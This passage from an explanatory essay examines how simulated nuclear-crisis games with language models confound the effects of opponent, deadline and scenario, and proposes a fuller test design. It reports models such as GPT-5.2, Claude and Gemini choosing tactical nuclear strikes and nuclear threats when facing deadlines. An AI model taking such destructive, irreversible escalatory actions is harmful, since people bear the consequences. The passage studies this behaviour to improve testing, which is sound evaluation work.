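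Rules for self-driving cars define more clearly which opponents count. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for testing automated driving on highways, focuses on collisions that are *reasonably foreseeable and preventable*. Testers can use traffic data to judge what is foreseeable, and a competent, careful human driver is the usual benchmark for what is preventable. If another car swerves into the lane too late for such a driver to react, the collision doesn't count against the software.

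Both halves of that standard are harder to apply to a weapon. Past traffic is a fair guide to future traffic because other drivers don't usually study a car's software for weaknesses, but a military adversary gains by acting in ways its past behavior doesn't suggest. There is also no agreed equivalent of the careful driver when two autonomous weapons fight each other, since the exchange may be too fast for any human to take part. Testers could instead use regret, which measures how far the system falls short of the best alternative policy, and report separately any attack that no policy could withstand.

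## What simulated conflicts show when the opponent changes

Researchers have begun to simulate international crises with a language model in charge of each side. These games are closer to military escalation than driving tests are, and the models are easy to swap. To learn how swapping a model changes the outcome, researchers have to keep the scenario the same and play each pairing often enough to rule out chance. Most published games do not meet both conditions.

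### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in command of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which doesn't have to match the announcement. Both sides act at the same time. The models choose from 30 actions described in words. Payne scores these actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration scores 125, a tactical nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear threat against major cities 850.

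The side with the higher score generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. The rules therefore reward a side for escalating further than its opponent. An action at 125 or above also has a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder by accident, and only the side responsible learns that it was a mistake.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups. Its highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude's median high score was around 850 in both groups.

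Payne attributes the change to time pressure. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat." Payne suspects that training gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, one the model can cross when defeat is imminent.

But the opponents changed along with the deadlines:

| Pairing | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
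|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 3 (Claude won 3) | 3 (Claude won 2) |
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 3 (Claude won 3) | 3 (GPT-5.2 won 3) |
| Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 1 (Gemini won) | 5 (GPT-5.2 won 3) |
| Claude and itself | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini and itself | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 played Gemini once without a deadline and five times with one, and it played itself only without one, so its two medians come from different mixtures of opponents. The games between Claude and GPT-5.2 avoid this problem because three had a deadline and three did not. Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one. Even if deadlines made no difference, a 3–3 record would have all of Claude's wins in the same group one time in ten, because this happens in two of the 20 ways to arrange three wins among six games.

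The scenarios changed too. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of running the same ones with and without a deadline, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The games without a deadline are about alliances and rising powers. One of the deadline scenarios tells each side that its opponent is about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action." A model that strikes in this scenario may be responding to those instructions rather than to the deadline.

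The briefings don't explain everything, because another deadline scenario, a race for rare minerals, contains no such encouragement. GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 in one of its two games there, apparently against Claude, and at 725 in the other, apparently against Gemini. The difference could be an effect of the opponent, but GPT-5.2 also led a different country in each game, and it played each opponent only once in this scenario.

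### What the 95 percent figure counts

The study's most quoted finding is that 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21, involved nuclear weapons. Payne uses this figure for two different findings. In one passage, it is the share of games in which *both* sides at least signaled that they might use nuclear weapons. In another, it is the share with "tactical nuclear use," meaning at least one side took an action scored at 450 or above.

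Both can be true. Payne's figures for each model imply that 32 of the 42 sides reached 450, which is consistent with 20 games if both sides did so in 12 of them. But two of the actions in this category, at 850 and 950, are threats, not strikes. Payne mentions that three times a side could threaten a strategic attack without the full territorial effect, which under the rules applies only after someone has used a nuclear weapon. So the number of games with an actual strike could be lower than 20.

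The figure also doesn't show how often a particular model would reach 450. GPT-5.2 did so in only one of its four no-deadline games against other models, and in the other three only its opponent did. Testers would therefore record four failures for GPT-5.2 if they counted every game in which either side reached 450, but one if they counted only its own actions.

### Escalation by pairing

The closest thing to a controlled change of opponent is a set of three games in the alliance scenario, where each side's allies are watching to see whether it backs down:

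| Pairing | Highest score by either side | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 | 40 turns |

Payne concludes that who was playing mattered more than the balance of forces. GPT-5.2 led the same country in the same story in the second and third games, so its opponent was the main difference. Replacing a copy of GPT-5.2 with Claude raised the highest score from 125 to 575. GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so Claude took the action at 575. The new opponent made the crisis much more dangerous but changed GPT-5.2's behavior much less.

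With one game per pairing, luck could account for part of the difference. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and produced two of the study's three strategic nuclear wars. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scored at 950 and 725, and the simulator raised both to 1,000. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Even three games per pairing wouldn't rule out luck, because a pair that fails in 37 percent of games will fail three times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

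The matches between copies of the same model can't be compared because each used a different scenario. Claude's match against itself, about a rising power, reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Gemini's, in the mineral race, got there on turn 1 and ended on turn 9. GPT-5.2's, in the alliance scenario, got there on turn 6 and ran for 40 turns. Payne argues that Claude's match escalated quickly because each copy believed the other's threats. However, the two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and they never went beyond signaling.

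Exchanges rarely de-escalated once they turned nuclear. After a model acted at 450 or above, its opponent chose a milder action on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. This happened after 2 of GPT-5.2's 7 such actions, 1 of Claude's 12, and 1 of Gemini's 9. These numbers are too small to show whether the models responded differently to different opponents.

Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. If testers used only these three models as opponents, the opponents would differ in style but none would concede. The testers would never learn whether a system keeps attacking an opponent that has offered to withdraw.

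### Changing an aim, an ending or a story

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found little escalation in a similar crisis until they changed one side's goal. They gave two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, a long-running border dispute and let the players set their own goals. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides backed down again, this time without demonstrations. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

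League and Dawson suggest that the aims written into a game, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause escalation. They played only a few runs of each version and say that these can't settle the question. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

The third version effectively gave Blue a new opponent. A language model's policy depends on its instructions as well as its training, so testers can build several opponents from one model by giving it different aims. Asking it to play different characters may not be enough, though. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models couldn't reproduce meaningful differences between opponents' characters.

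A much larger experiment has enough runs but apparently no mixed pairings. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack alone, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Each model played 20 games in each of four versions, seemingly always against copies of itself:

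| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, with three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know that there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Every version lasted at most 10 periods, so the third changed only what the players knew. That makes it a cleaner test of a deadline than Payne's. Sonnet never went to war in 20 games when it didn't know the end point, and always did when it knew. This supports Payne's view that a known ending can sharply change how a restrained model behaves, although no player in Chupilkin's game is losing territory as the end approaches.

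The average for the first version hides large differences between models. Chupilkin's figures work out to war in 19 of 20 games for GPT-5, 18 for Gemini, 15 for GPT-5 Mini and none for Sonnet. What would happen if Sonnet met GPT-5? Nearly all the wars in this version began in the first period, before a player could learn anything about its opponent. So each model's chance of attacking at the start should be the same whoever it faces. If a is the chance that one copy of GPT-5 attacks, and two copies decide independently, then

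1 − (1 − a)² = 19/20,

which gives a ≈ 0.78. Sonnet would therefore find itself at war in about 78 percent of games against GPT-5, without any change in its own policy. The assumption of independence holds up well. Applied to all four models, it predicts that both sides would attack at once in about 26 games, and Chupilkin counted 27.

This calculation works only because the first attack ends the game, so neither side can escalate in response to the other. In the version with messages, an opponent's behavior could in principle matter, but 33 of the 34 wars also began in the first period, before anyone had read a message. The drop in wars must therefore have come mostly from players knowing that a channel existed, rather than from what their opponents wrote.

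Bigger and more detailed games don't necessarily reveal more about the effect of opponents. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Across 3,604 games, all eight models escalated more when the story raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its usual level. These results compare games with different stories. If all the players in a game read the same story, the comparison doesn't show whether a model escalated because of what it read or because the others escalated first.

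Researchers have also played different models against each other in simpler games. Payne summarizes an earlier study he wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile players. This resembles GPT-5.2's losses in the games without a deadline, although the tournaments used an earlier generation of models.

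It is also unclear whether a language model is a plausible stand-in for a human adversary. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Agreement was lowest in a scenario about the Arctic and highest in one about a wildfire. A model that matches people's opening moves may therefore be a poor guide to their later responses, which escalation depends on. The study also compared the models with students, not with commanders in a real crisis.

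### Learned pilots

Some air combat tests have the opposite design, changing the opponents while keeping the scenario much the same. In the August 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in guns-only dogfights. The programs first fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then each other. The winner, a program trained by reinforcement learning at the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

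The program had not trained against that pilot, so the match is evidence that its skill carried over to an unfamiliar opponent. But all five wins came against one pilot, who had little time to look for a weakness like the one the ring attack exposed in KataGo. Both sides were also trying to shoot each other down from the start, so the trials couldn't show whether one program would provoke another into firing. In 2023, DARPA moved on to real dogfights between a crewed F-16 and the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by computer, but it didn't announce who won.

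### A design that separates system, opponent and scenario

To separate the three effects, testers need to run every system against every opponent in every scenario. Suppose a system fails at these rates against two opponents:

| | Opponent X | Opponent Y |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 10% | 30% |
| Deadline | 40% | 90% |

In the full table, switching from opponent X to opponent Y adds 20 percentage points to the failure rate without a deadline and 50 with one. The 30-point difference is an *interaction*, meaning that the opponent's effect depends on the deadline, so no single number describes that effect well. Testers who ran X only without a deadline and Y only with one would see failures rise from 10 to 90 percent, and could attribute all 80 points to either the opponent or the deadline.

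Testers would fix the system first. For a language model, that includes its version, instructions, memory and randomness settings. They would then choose perhaps six opponents:

- a copy of the system
- a different model
- that second model again, with orders to win the dispute
- a scripted opponent that answers each action with the next one up the ladder
- a scripted opponent that makes concessions
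- an opponent trained to make the system fail

Each scenario would come in two versions that differ only in the deadline. The system would play both sides of every scenario, since Payne's two countries have different forces and one is always the aggressor. Testers would also keep the description of the opponent the same. Payne told the model leading the first country that the second country's leader was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, no matter which model played that leader. A system might escalate because of this description even against a peaceful opponent. Testers could study that effect separately by varying the description.

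Six opponents, four scenarios, two deadline versions and two sides to play make 96 combinations. Twenty runs of each would take 1,920 games per system, or 3,840 for two systems, which is slightly more than Adl and Williams ran. Each opponent would face each system in 320 games. For a failure rate near 50 percent, the standard error would be about 2.8 percentage points for one opponent and 4 for the difference between two. It would be about 8 points for an interaction like the one in the table, so testers studying interactions need more runs.

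These errors apply only to the chosen scenarios and opponents, so testers should hold back a few other opponents for checking repairs.

For every game, testers would record the highest level reached by either side, the system's own highest level, which side first crossed each threshold, and whether the level was still rising at the end. They would also log every accident and run some games with accidents switched off.

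Testers could save selected games partway through and continue each one many times with different opponents. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns before choosing a nuclear campaign on turn 19. Testers could return to turn 18, keep the history the same, and replace the opponent from there on. GPT-5.2's first new choice would reflect only that history, since both sides move at once. Any consistent differences on later turns would come from the new opponent.
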